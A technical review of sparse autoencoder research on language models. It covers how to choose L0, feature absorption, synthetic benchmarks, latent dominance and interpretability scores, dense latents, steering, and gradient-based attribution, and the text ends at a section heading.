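In the 50-feature data, an L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, although many latents stayed correct. At this L0, minimizing reconstruction error doesn't favor wrong features, but it no longer rules them out. Suppose an input contains only $\mathbf{f}_1$ and the SAE may use two latents. Latents along $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2$, each at half strength, add up to exactly $\mathbf{f}_1$, so the error is zero even though neither latent matches a feature.

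Training recovers more easily from an L0 that starts too high than from one that starts too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. Even then, they contained traces of the features that had no latent of their own.

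To look for the right L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the latents' directions overlap. With M latents, they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, they point in slightly similar directions. For example, two otherwise perpendicular unit-length latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

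### The search for the right L0 in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. On the Llama model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a long range of higher L0 values, so the minimum was not much of a guide. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise steeply as L0 fell just below about 200.

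The same L0 gave the best results in sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a known concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a benchmark of more than 100 such tasks. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. On 61 classification tasks, with one latent per task, scores improved and then worsened as the number of active latents (L0) grew. But simple explanations based on token patterns fitted the latents better at lower L0.

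The significance of the agreement at 200 depends on how reliable the probing benchmark is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared it with five other tests of SAE quality and found it the most reliable. Repeating it on the same SAE with one or five latents per task changed the score by only about 0.2%. But it was poor at separating similar SAEs. With 16 latents per task, the setting behind some of the *Sparse but Wrong* results, a different one of four variants of the same design scored best in each of three training runs. A broad peak around 200 is still believable because the sweep runs from very low L0 to the thousands, but the peak's exact location is uncertain.

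A good probing score is also weak evidence that the latents are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with either the latents' directions or their encoder weights held at or near random values. On a smaller set of probing tasks, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

A single L0 may not suit every latent in a dictionary. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at how strongly the latents' directions line up with ordinary activation vectors. Some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed worse. They suspect the same L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

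### Feature absorption

In the two-feature example with both probabilities at 0.4, $\mathbf{f}_2$ never occurs without $\mathbf{f}_1$. The SAE can then do better than tilting its first latent by leaving that latent on $\mathbf{f}_1$ and pointing the other along $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$. It then reconstructs each input perfectly with a single latent, but the latent for $\mathbf{f}_1$ is inactive whenever $\mathbf{f}_2$ is present.

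*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption and reports it in real dictionaries. Its main example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. One dictionary, with an L0 of 59, has a latent that activates on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". That component is about a fifth as large as in the general latent, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Someone who labeled the general latent from its typical examples would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter of "short".

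Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. In a synthetic test with four features, a general feature is present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. Correct latents for these two features would give an average L0 of 0.30. Full absorption lowers it to 0.25 without worsening reconstruction, and the trained SAE learned this solution.

An L1 penalty also rewards partial absorption. Suppose the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of the general direction. When both features are present, the general latent's activation falls from 1 to 1 − δ, so the total falls from 2 to 2 − δ. This assumes the specific latent's direction can grow longer as it absorbs more. If all directions must have length 1, the total at full absorption is 1.41 instead of 1, still less than the 2 without absorption.

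Measures of concentration have the same problem. If one latent replaces two equally active ones, (L1/L2)² falls from 2 to 1, just as L0 does. Partial absorption can lower (L1/L2)² even when L0 stays the same. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, the two latents had activations of 1.27 and 0.22 on one input. L0 is still 2 on that input, but (L1/L2)² computed from the activations is 1.3. A reader would think the explanation had become more concentrated, although the general latent is barely active on an input where its feature is fully present.

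To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues use the first letters of tokens, because the right answer is always known:

1. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the full activation vector.
2. They find the latent or latents that best detect each letter. They add another latent only if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
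3. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
4. They count a token as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect when ablated and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

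Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. Absorption rates were higher in dictionaries with a lower L0 and in those with 65,000 latents rather than 16,000. At low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision but low recall, meaning they were usually right when they activated but often failed to activate when they should have. At high L0, the pattern reversed.

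The first-letter latents had the best average F1 at an L0 of 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-2-2b, and at 50–100 in the later layers. Both ranges are well below the value of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* reports for the same model. The SAEs differed in training and size, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the choice of concept matters. Even among letters, the best L0 varied. Rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0, while others peaked around 30 to 50. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading a single best L0 from the averages and conclude that changing L0 or the dictionary size can't eliminate absorption.

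### SynthSAEBench

Data with 5 or 50 features is far simpler than a language model's activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) introduced a much larger standard dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is. Two features with the same parent never occur together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features are far more frequent than others, and there are random correlations between features. On average, 34 features are present at once.

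They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They deliberately made the dictionaries too small for the data, because SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. Two of the types are new to this discussion. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input several times, using only its first 128 latents, then its first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put general features first. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

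The types ranked very differently by reconstruction than by how well their latents matched the true features:

| SAE type | Reconstruction | Match with the true features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Middle | Middle |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best |

The remaining type, the standard SAE with an L1 penalty, did poorly on both measures in a variant of the data with deeper trees. The pattern mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, frequencies and trees. But Matryoshka SAEs lost much of their lead at the lowest L0, where many of their latents almost never activated.

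Matching Pursuit is the clearest example of what is wrong with judging SAEs by the reconstruction-sparsity plot. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by squeezing them into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs' reconstruction got worse. Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the true features less well. It reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

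No SAE recovered the features fully at any L0. The best F1, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88, whereas linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974. The information was therefore available in the activation vectors, but the SAEs failed to separate it. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as in the first-letter experiments.

### How far the synthetic evidence reaches

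*Sparse but Wrong*, the absorption study and SynthSAEBench share a lead author, so independent tests are valuable. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at once, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When some features were much more frequent than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly frequent ones. TopK recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

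When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered 3. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible in that dataset, so having the correct L0 was not enough for the other designs. The difference between TopK and BatchTopK also casts doubt on the expectation in *Sparse but Wrong* that its BatchTopK results carry over to TopK.

There is therefore little reason to think that a lower L0 is always better. For a given dataset and dictionary size, an L0 below the right value gives worse features, and the damage may not show up in the reconstruction error. This conclusion assumes only that features add up linearly and sometimes occur together. The estimate that the right L0 for Gemma-2-2b is about 200 is much less certain, because it relies on indirect signs of feature quality.

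It is unclear whether the "true features" of these datasets have counterparts in a trained model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data built to match its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Also, if two features nearly always occur together, later layers may respond only to their sum. A latent for the sum would then describe the computation better than two separate latents.

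The synthetic vectors also don't feed into later layers or affect any output, so a latent in these experiments has an activation and a direction but no effect to measure. Dominance, which Zhang and Wang also checked on synthetic data, doesn't measure effect either, because it is a share of activation. These experiments can show that a low L0 produced the wrong latents, but not how many latents carry the effect on a prediction such as "Paris".

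## Surveys of trained dictionaries: do L0 and dominance track interpretability and usefulness?

Even without a list of a language model's true features, researchers can score many trained dictionaries in several ways and check whether the scores correlate. If L0 is a good guide, dictionaries with fewer active latents should be easier to explain and work better in practical tests. In the surveys so far, whether they do depends on how researchers measure interpretability and which test they choose.

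### How much of the activation a few latents hold

Zhang and Wang surveyed more than 600 SAEs. They trained 162 themselves and took the rest from public collections. The language models are small, mostly between 70 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and include GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, an open model built for research. The survey covers seven SAE types, two of which this report has not yet described. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder selects which latents are active and another sets how strongly they activate. P-anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually brings it closer to a count of active latents.

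They rank latents by mean dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over all tokens. A latent that accounts for 20% of the activation on 1% of tokens has the same mean dominance (0.2%) as one that accounts for 0.4% on half of all tokens.

The ten most frequently firing latents held a median of 7.8% of the activation, but their share was below 3.8% in a quarter of the dictionaries and above 12.4% in another quarter. In the most extreme cases, one latent held up to 60%.

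Zhang and Wang also summed each latent's activation over the whole text sample. In the median dictionary, the top 3.3% of latents accounted for half of the total and the top 26.6% for 90%. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 540 and 4,360. Because different latents are active on different tokens, these figures don't measure how many latents hold most of the activation on any one token. Effective sparsity, the mass count at 75% or 95%, would measure that. Zhang and Wang define it but list only L0 in their tables, so it remains unclear how much L0 overstates the number of latents that hold most of the activation.

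### Larger shares when fewer latents are active

A lower L0 often went with higher dominance. Zhang and Wang grouped their GPT-2 dictionaries by SAE type and size, and in 17 of the 18 groups the ten most frequent latents had a larger share in the sparser dictionaries. They suspect that training achieves sparsity by silencing weak latents while a few others contribute more.

Some of this is arithmetic. If all active latents had equal activations, ten always-active latents would hold a share of 10/L0, which is 10% when L0 is 100 and 20% when L0 is 50, even though the activations are equal in both cases. The table compares this share with the medians that Zhang and Wang report for each SAE type.

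| SAE type | Median L0 | 10/L0 | Measured share of the ten most frequent latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 49 | 20.4% | 15.1% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| TopK | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| P-anneal | 292 | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| ReLU | 354 | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Gated | 1,383 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The comparison is rough because the medians cover different mixes of models, and the most frequent latents are not always active. In the typical TopK dictionary, even the most frequent latent fires on only about 60% of tokens, so a fair benchmark is below 6%, and the measured share is about twice that. Still, the sparsest types are fairly close to what equal activations would produce. The largest excess is in P-anneal and ReLU dictionaries, which have several times as many active latents. High dominance in a sparse dictionary is therefore weak evidence that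 its activations are unusually unequal. Reporting an effective number of latents alongside L0 would help distinguish unequal activations from a small number of active latents.

The evidence for the trend is also uneven. Each of the 18 GPT-2 groups contains only three dictionaries, and three unrelated points give a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. Seventeen of the 18 groups agree on the direction, which is unlikely to be luck, but all of them come from the same layer of the same model, so they are not independent tests.

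On Pythia and Gemma, with six dictionaries in each group, ReLU and P-anneal dictionaries showed correlations of about 0.84 or higher at every size. TopK dictionaries on Gemma showed almost no trend. This is surprising, because the benchmark share falls from 50% to under 2% as L0 rises from 20 to 640, which should produce a trend by itself. Something must offset that fall. The most frequent latents may fire less often when only 20 latents can be active at once.

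### Are dominant latents harder to explain?

To score latents separately at different levels of dominance, Zhang and Wang use a test they call DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation):

1. They run the language model on short excerpts, typically 1,600 of them with 16 tokens each, and compute each latent's mean dominance. They drop latents that fire in fewer than 80 excerpts, sort the rest into four quarters by dominance, and sample 20 latents from each quarter.
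2. A second language model reads the 20 excerpts that activate a latent most strongly, without seeing the activation values, and writes a short explanation.
3. A judge model, which sees only the explanation, ranks three new excerpts by how strongly they activate the latent. One has high activation, one medium and one low.
4. The latent's score is the share of 20 such questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Guessing would give about 17%.

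Most automated tests check only whether a latent fires, so they can't distinguish a correct explanation from one that confuses strong and medium activation. To check that a ranking test can, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial latents, each with a correct explanation and another that swapped the strong and medium cases. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 latents on the ranking test, but for at most 22 on the tests that check only whether the latent fires.

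On real dictionaries, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 65% of the dictionaries showed a gap in the same direction. But the difference is small, less than half a question out of 20.

The difference also varies a lot. The dominant quarter scored 5.9 points lower in BatchTopK dictionaries and 5.1 lower in TopK, but about a point higher in JumpReLU and nearly two points higher in Gated. It scored 2.7 points higher in the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small. The dominant quarter had a deficit in 75% of the dictionaries on Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42–50% of those on Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models (8 to 32 billion parameters), which is no more than we would expect if dominance made no difference.

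Where the gap appeared, it persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations and when they compared latents with similar firing frequencies. It also persisted on six dictionaries when they changed the models that wrote and judged the explanations, but its size ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on the pairing. On two dictionaries where the ranking test showed gaps of about 10 and 12 points, a standard test of whether the latent fires showed no gap. It may be harder to predict how strongly a dominant latent fires than whether it fires.

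Zhang and Wang attribute the exceptions to high L0. Their Gated dictionaries had a median L0 of 1,383, more than the number of dimensions in the activation vectors, and at that level every latent's share is tiny. But when they grouped all the dictionaries by L0, 50% to 68% of each group showed a significant deficit, including the group with L0 between 1,000 and 5,000. Since the deficit is common even at such high L0, L0 alone doesn't convincingly explain why Gated SAEs lack it.

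They also trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, so no judge was needed. They measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second best. This margin was significantly smaller for the dominant quarter of latents in 71 of the SAEs. That was true of all 15 JumpReLU SAEs, which supports the L0 explanation for that type, but of only 3 of the 15 Gated SAEs.

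Other measurements on the same kind of data make the result harder to interpret. Dominant latents correlated more strongly with their best single concept than the rest did (0.45 against 0.27), so in that sense they matched single concepts better. They also correlated more strongly with "either of two concepts" (0.62 against 0.36). A further test measured how consistently one concept was present when a latent fired. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the dominant quarter scored about 0.09 and the rest about 0.11. The difference is consistent, but neither group came close to isolating the concepts.

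Even a large gap between quarters would be weak evidence about the few most dominant latents. If 2,000 latents pass the filter, the dominant quarter contains 500, and a random sample of 20 from that quarter will usually include none of the ten most dominant.

### Near-duplicates

Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicates as the average active latent. Few latents in the dominant quarter had one, between 0.2% and 3.8% depending on the SAE type. Near-duplicates were much more common among the ten most dominant latents, 21–40% of which had one within the dominant quarter.

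Such pairs can inflate an effective number, as splitting dictionary A's largest latent did. But latents with similar directions don't always fire together. About 30% of pairs with similar directions fired on nearly the same tokens, and 22% fired on largely separate ones.

One pair from a Pythia dictionary is a real example of sharding, in which latents with similar directions fire on separate inputs. One latent fires in contexts with "the", and the other in contexts with possessives such as "whose". Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations, on prompts where neither was naturally active, raised the score for the next word "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

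### What the most frequent latents do

Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as "those contributing most to model computation", but dominance measures activation rather than effect, so it can't establish this. They acknowledge that a latent's causal use also depends on what later layers do with it. Experiments on frequently firing latents give some idea of how far activation and effect can differ.

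Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are usually called dense. They are hard to label from the text that activates them, and many researchers suspected that they were a side effect of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activation vectors, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. This indicates that dense latents result mostly from the model's activations rather than from SAE training.

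Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An active latent can only add its direction, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A redundancy test based on similar directions misses these pairs, although a reader could treat each pair as a single unit.

Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent:

- Position latents track how far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
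- Context-binding latents track the current topic, and what they stand for changes from one text to another.
- Nullspace latents write in directions that have little direct effect on the scores of next tokens.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that start with the same letter.
- Meaningful-word latents respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group.
- PCA latents reconstruct the single direction in which the activation vectors vary most.

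These account for less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

The nullspace latents are the most useful for judging dominance. In one late-layer dictionary, they made up 40% of the dense latents. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of some of these latents, the uncertainty of the model's predictions barely changed. A large share of activation would make those latents look more important than they are, at least for this output.

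One nullspace pair, however, had a much larger effect than randomly chosen latents. Before computing its final scores, the model rescales the activation vector to a standard size. If a latent adds a large component that doesn't directly affect the scores, the rescaling shrinks everything else, so the scores move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, most of the effect disappeared. This effect can't be seen by looking only at which tokens the latent promotes.

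Context-binding latents raise a different problem, because such a latent may consistently track what a text is about and still look incoherent when its strongest examples come from unrelated texts. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other in a pair, then asked a judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The 16-token excerpts in DAME would also hide most of what position and topic latents respond to. Some of the lower scores for dominant latents may therefore reflect the test's limits, although nobody has measured how many.

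### Why an average over latents hides them

Dense latents make up less than 1% of that late-layer dictionary, or roughly 100 latents. Since each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, they supply more than ten of the active latents on an average token. They barely affect an ordinary average over the dictionary, but someone reading the active latents on each token will see them constantly.

The obvious remedy is to weight each latent's interpretability score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $\nu_i$, the fraction of tokens on which it is active:

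$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \qquad\qquad \bar{s}_{\nu} = \frac{\sum_i \nu_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \nu_i}$$

The first average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The second is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all occasions on which a latent is active. Its denominator is the mean L0, because the firing frequencies add up to the average number of active latents per token.

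Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80. A hundred of the latents are dense, each firing on 20% of tokens and scoring 50% for interpretability. The others score 90%. The dense latents barely change the ordinary average, which is 89.8%. But they make up 20 of the 80 active latents on an average token, so the frequency-weighted average is 80%.

Zhang and Wang propose a similar average weighted by mean dominance. If the dense latents in the example held 40% of the activation, that average would be 74%. Unlike frequency weighting, which counts an active latent fully even when its activation is weak, dominance weighting adjusts for strength. Neither accounts for effect, so a nullspace latent that changes nothing could still lower both averages.

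These averages also give researchers a reason to remove dense latents. Researchers at Google DeepMind, who developed JumpReLU, have tried to do so by changing the training objective. Sun and colleagues object that this makes an SAE less likely to represent signals that the model uses on most tokens. Position in a sentence, for example, is relevant to almost every prediction, so a latent for it will always raise L0, and that increase may be justified.

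### L0 and explanation scores

Zhang and Wang also tested directly whether dictionaries with a lower L0 are easier to explain. They computed the correlation between L0 and ranking accuracy in 88 groups, holding the SAE type and dictionary size fixed. Lower L0 went with better scores in 60% of the groups and with worse scores in the rest. Only 3.4% of the correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. For the most dominant quarter of latents, by contrast, higher L0 went with better scores in 57% of the groups. Most groups contain only a few dictionaries, so the test could have missed a modest trend, though probably not a strong and general one.

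The results differ when explanations are scored on how well they predict whether a latent fires. In 246 dictionaries from a public benchmark, Zhang and Wang compared these scores with how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. The rank correlation was −0.66, and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries. Since reconstruction usually gets worse as L0 falls, this suggests that sparser dictionaries have latents whose firing is easier to predict. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns fit latents better at low L0.

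So L0 seems to track one kind of interpretability. Having fewer active latents may make it easier to say when a latent fires, but not how strongly it fires.

### L0 and practical tests

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark behind those 246 dictionaries. It applies eight kinds of evaluation to SAEs that differ in type, size and sparsity, with L0 from about 20 to 640. The researchers kept the training settings as similar as possible so that differences in score would be easier to attribute.

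One of the tests, RAVEL, measures whether a single fact can be changed without disturbing related ones. The researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result, and let the model continue. Ideally, the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success of the intended change and the absence of side effects.

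Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0, whereas we would expect them to fall if fewer active latents meant cleaner control. But RAVEL passes the edited activations through the SAE's decoder, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost. Across the Gemma dictionaries, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.97 between RAVEL scores and how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions. The rise with L0 may therefore have more to do with reconstruction than with how neatly the latents separate facts.

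Scores on another test correlated negatively with reconstruction (−0.56). This test suppresses latents that are active on text about dangerous biology and checks whether the model gets worse at questions on that subject while keeping its other knowledge. A dictionary picked for its RAVEL score would tend to be poor at removing knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single configuration is best and decline to combine the tests into one number. Gao and colleagues similarly found that their quality measures gave conflicting results about L0. In the commonly used L0 range of 20 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on four of the tests and nearly best on a fifth. They did slightly worse than other types on the reconstruction-sparsity plot, as they had on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data. Several other types, designed mainly to improve results on that plot, were hard to tell apart on the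 rest of the benchmark.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 dictionaries

If people want interpretable latents in order to control a model, SAEs with more interpretable latents ought to be more useful for control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820, each with roughly 16,000 latents.

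The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model explain each latent and then predict which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they added a latent's direction to the steered model's activations while it answered an instruction. A judge gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

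They then compared every pair of SAEs, 4,005 in all, to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, was 0.30. This means that about 65% of pairs agreed, only modestly more than the 50% expected by chance.

The agreement depended on L0:

| Approximate L0 | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
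| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row compares only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly distinguishable from chance. The average over the six rows is 0.17, lower than the overall figure, and its confidence interval includes zero. Some of the overall agreement may therefore come from L0 affecting both scores.

Wang and colleagues also selected latents by their effect, amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the selected latents raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, with similar improvements on the other two models. They compared several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which would raise the score somewhat even if the groups differed only by luck. But the selected latents also outperformed those chosen by an earlier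 method based on output effects, so the measure probably does find useful latents.

They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective latents, but the evidence doesn't quite support this. The tau of −0.07 is the correlation between interpretability and the *percentage improvement* from selection, and a dictionary that starts low can improve by a large percentage and still steer badly. For example, a dictionary that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by only 100% but is better both before and after selection. To show that interpretability no longer matters, they would need to compare it with the final scores.

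### How far correlations between dictionaries can be trusted

The correlation between two measures across dictionaries can show that the one that is easier to compute is a poor substitute for the other. If L0 barely predicts ranking accuracy, researchers shouldn't report L0 as evidence of it, whatever the reason. A correlation is much less reliable evidence of cause, because dictionaries with different L0 values often differ in other ways too.

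Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when measuring feature absorption. In their first release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other types, but after the researchers improved the training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the original ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents had stopped firing altogether. Parts of these surveys give better evidence because they vary L0 while holding the model, SAE type, size and training fixed. Even then, changing L0 also changes reconstruction, the number of dead latents and how often the remaining latents fire.

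A trend across dictionaries also needn't hold among the latents within one. Dictionaries with higher average interpretability might steer slightly better even if, within each, the best latents for steering were the hardest to explain. And steering experiments measure what a latent can do when someone adds it to the activations, often at an unusual strength, rather than what it contributes on a token where it is already active. Two dictionaries could match on L0, dominance, explanation scores and steering, yet it might take three latents to account for the score of "Paris" in one and thirty in the other.

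## Attribution: how many active latents carry the estimated effect

To find out whether three latents or thirty account for the score of "Paris", we need to know how much each active latent affects that score. Ablating them one by one is slow when there are hundreds of latents and thousands of prompts, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients.

### Deriving the estimate

Keep everything else fixed and let $y(f)$ be the score for "Paris" as a function of one latent's activation. The latent's current activation is $f_i$ and its reference value, often zero, is $r_i$. The effect that ablation measures is

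$$\Delta_i = y(f_i) - y(r_i)$$

A Taylor expansion around the current activation approximates the ablated score from the slope and curvature at $f_i$. Rearranged, it gives

$$\Delta_i = \underbrace{(f_i - r_i)\,y'(f_i)}_{\text{attribution}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - r_i)^2\,y''(f_i) \;+\; \dots$$

Attribution keeps only the first term of the expansion. The slope $y'(f_i)$ is the dot product $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ of the output's gradient and the latent's direction, so one backward pass gives the slope for every latent. We could expand around the ablated value instead, but then each latent would need its own backward pass.

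The largest dropped term grows with the square of the change in activation. Attribution is therefore most accurate for small changes, and it is exact if the score is linear in the latent's activation.

### Adding the dictionary without changing the output

A latent has a gradient only if the SAE is part of the model's computation. Simply replacing the activation vector **x** with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ would change the output, and the attributions would then describe a slightly damaged model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, avoids this by passing the following vector to the later layers:

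$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \text{sg}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

The stop-gradient function sg returns its input unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, so the later layers receive exactly **x**. In the backward pass only the first $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ depends on the latents, so each latent gets the gradient it would have if the later layers received the reconstruction. The reconstruction error stays in the activation vector but receives no attribution.

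### Saturation

Attribution can be badly wrong when small changes in a latent's activation barely affect the output. Suppose the score is $y = 1 - e^{-f}$, where $f$ is the activation, so the score rises steeply at first and then levels off. At $f = 3$, removing the latent lowers the score by 0.95, but the slope is only 0.05, so activation times gradient gives 0.15.

| Method | Estimated effect |
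| --- | --- |
| Ablation (exact) | 0.95 |
| Attribution | 0.15 |
| Attribution with the second-order term | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 0.94 |

This also distorts concentration. If a second latent has a linear effect of 0.15, attribution gives the two latents equal shares, so the effective number, (L1/L2)², is 2. Ablation gives the first latent 86% of the total, which lowers the effective number to 1.3.

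Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over the whole path from the reference value to the current activation:

$$(f_i - r_i)\int_0^1 y'\big(r_i + t\,(f_i - r_i)\big)\,dt \;=\; y(f_i) - y(r_i)$$

The two sides are equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points, and each point requires another pass through the model.

The equality holds when one latent moves at a time. Moving all the latents together takes less compute. Their attributions then add up to the total change, but they may not match the effects of ablating each latent individually. For example, suppose two latents each have an activation of 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but integrated gradients along the joint path give each an effect of 0.5.

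In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the nonlinearity at the component itself. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on local curvature made the estimates worse.

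The alternative in *When Attribution Patching Lies* computes the second-order term for the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the attribution gives a warning score. In the saturation example the score is 0.22 / 0.15, or about 1.5, so the correction is larger than the estimate. As the table shows, one correction may not be enough when the change is large. Splitting the change into K steps and correcting each one reduces the maximum error in proportion to 1/K². On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The paper leaves open how much curvature an SAE's own encoder adds.

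### When a gradient can stand in for an ablation

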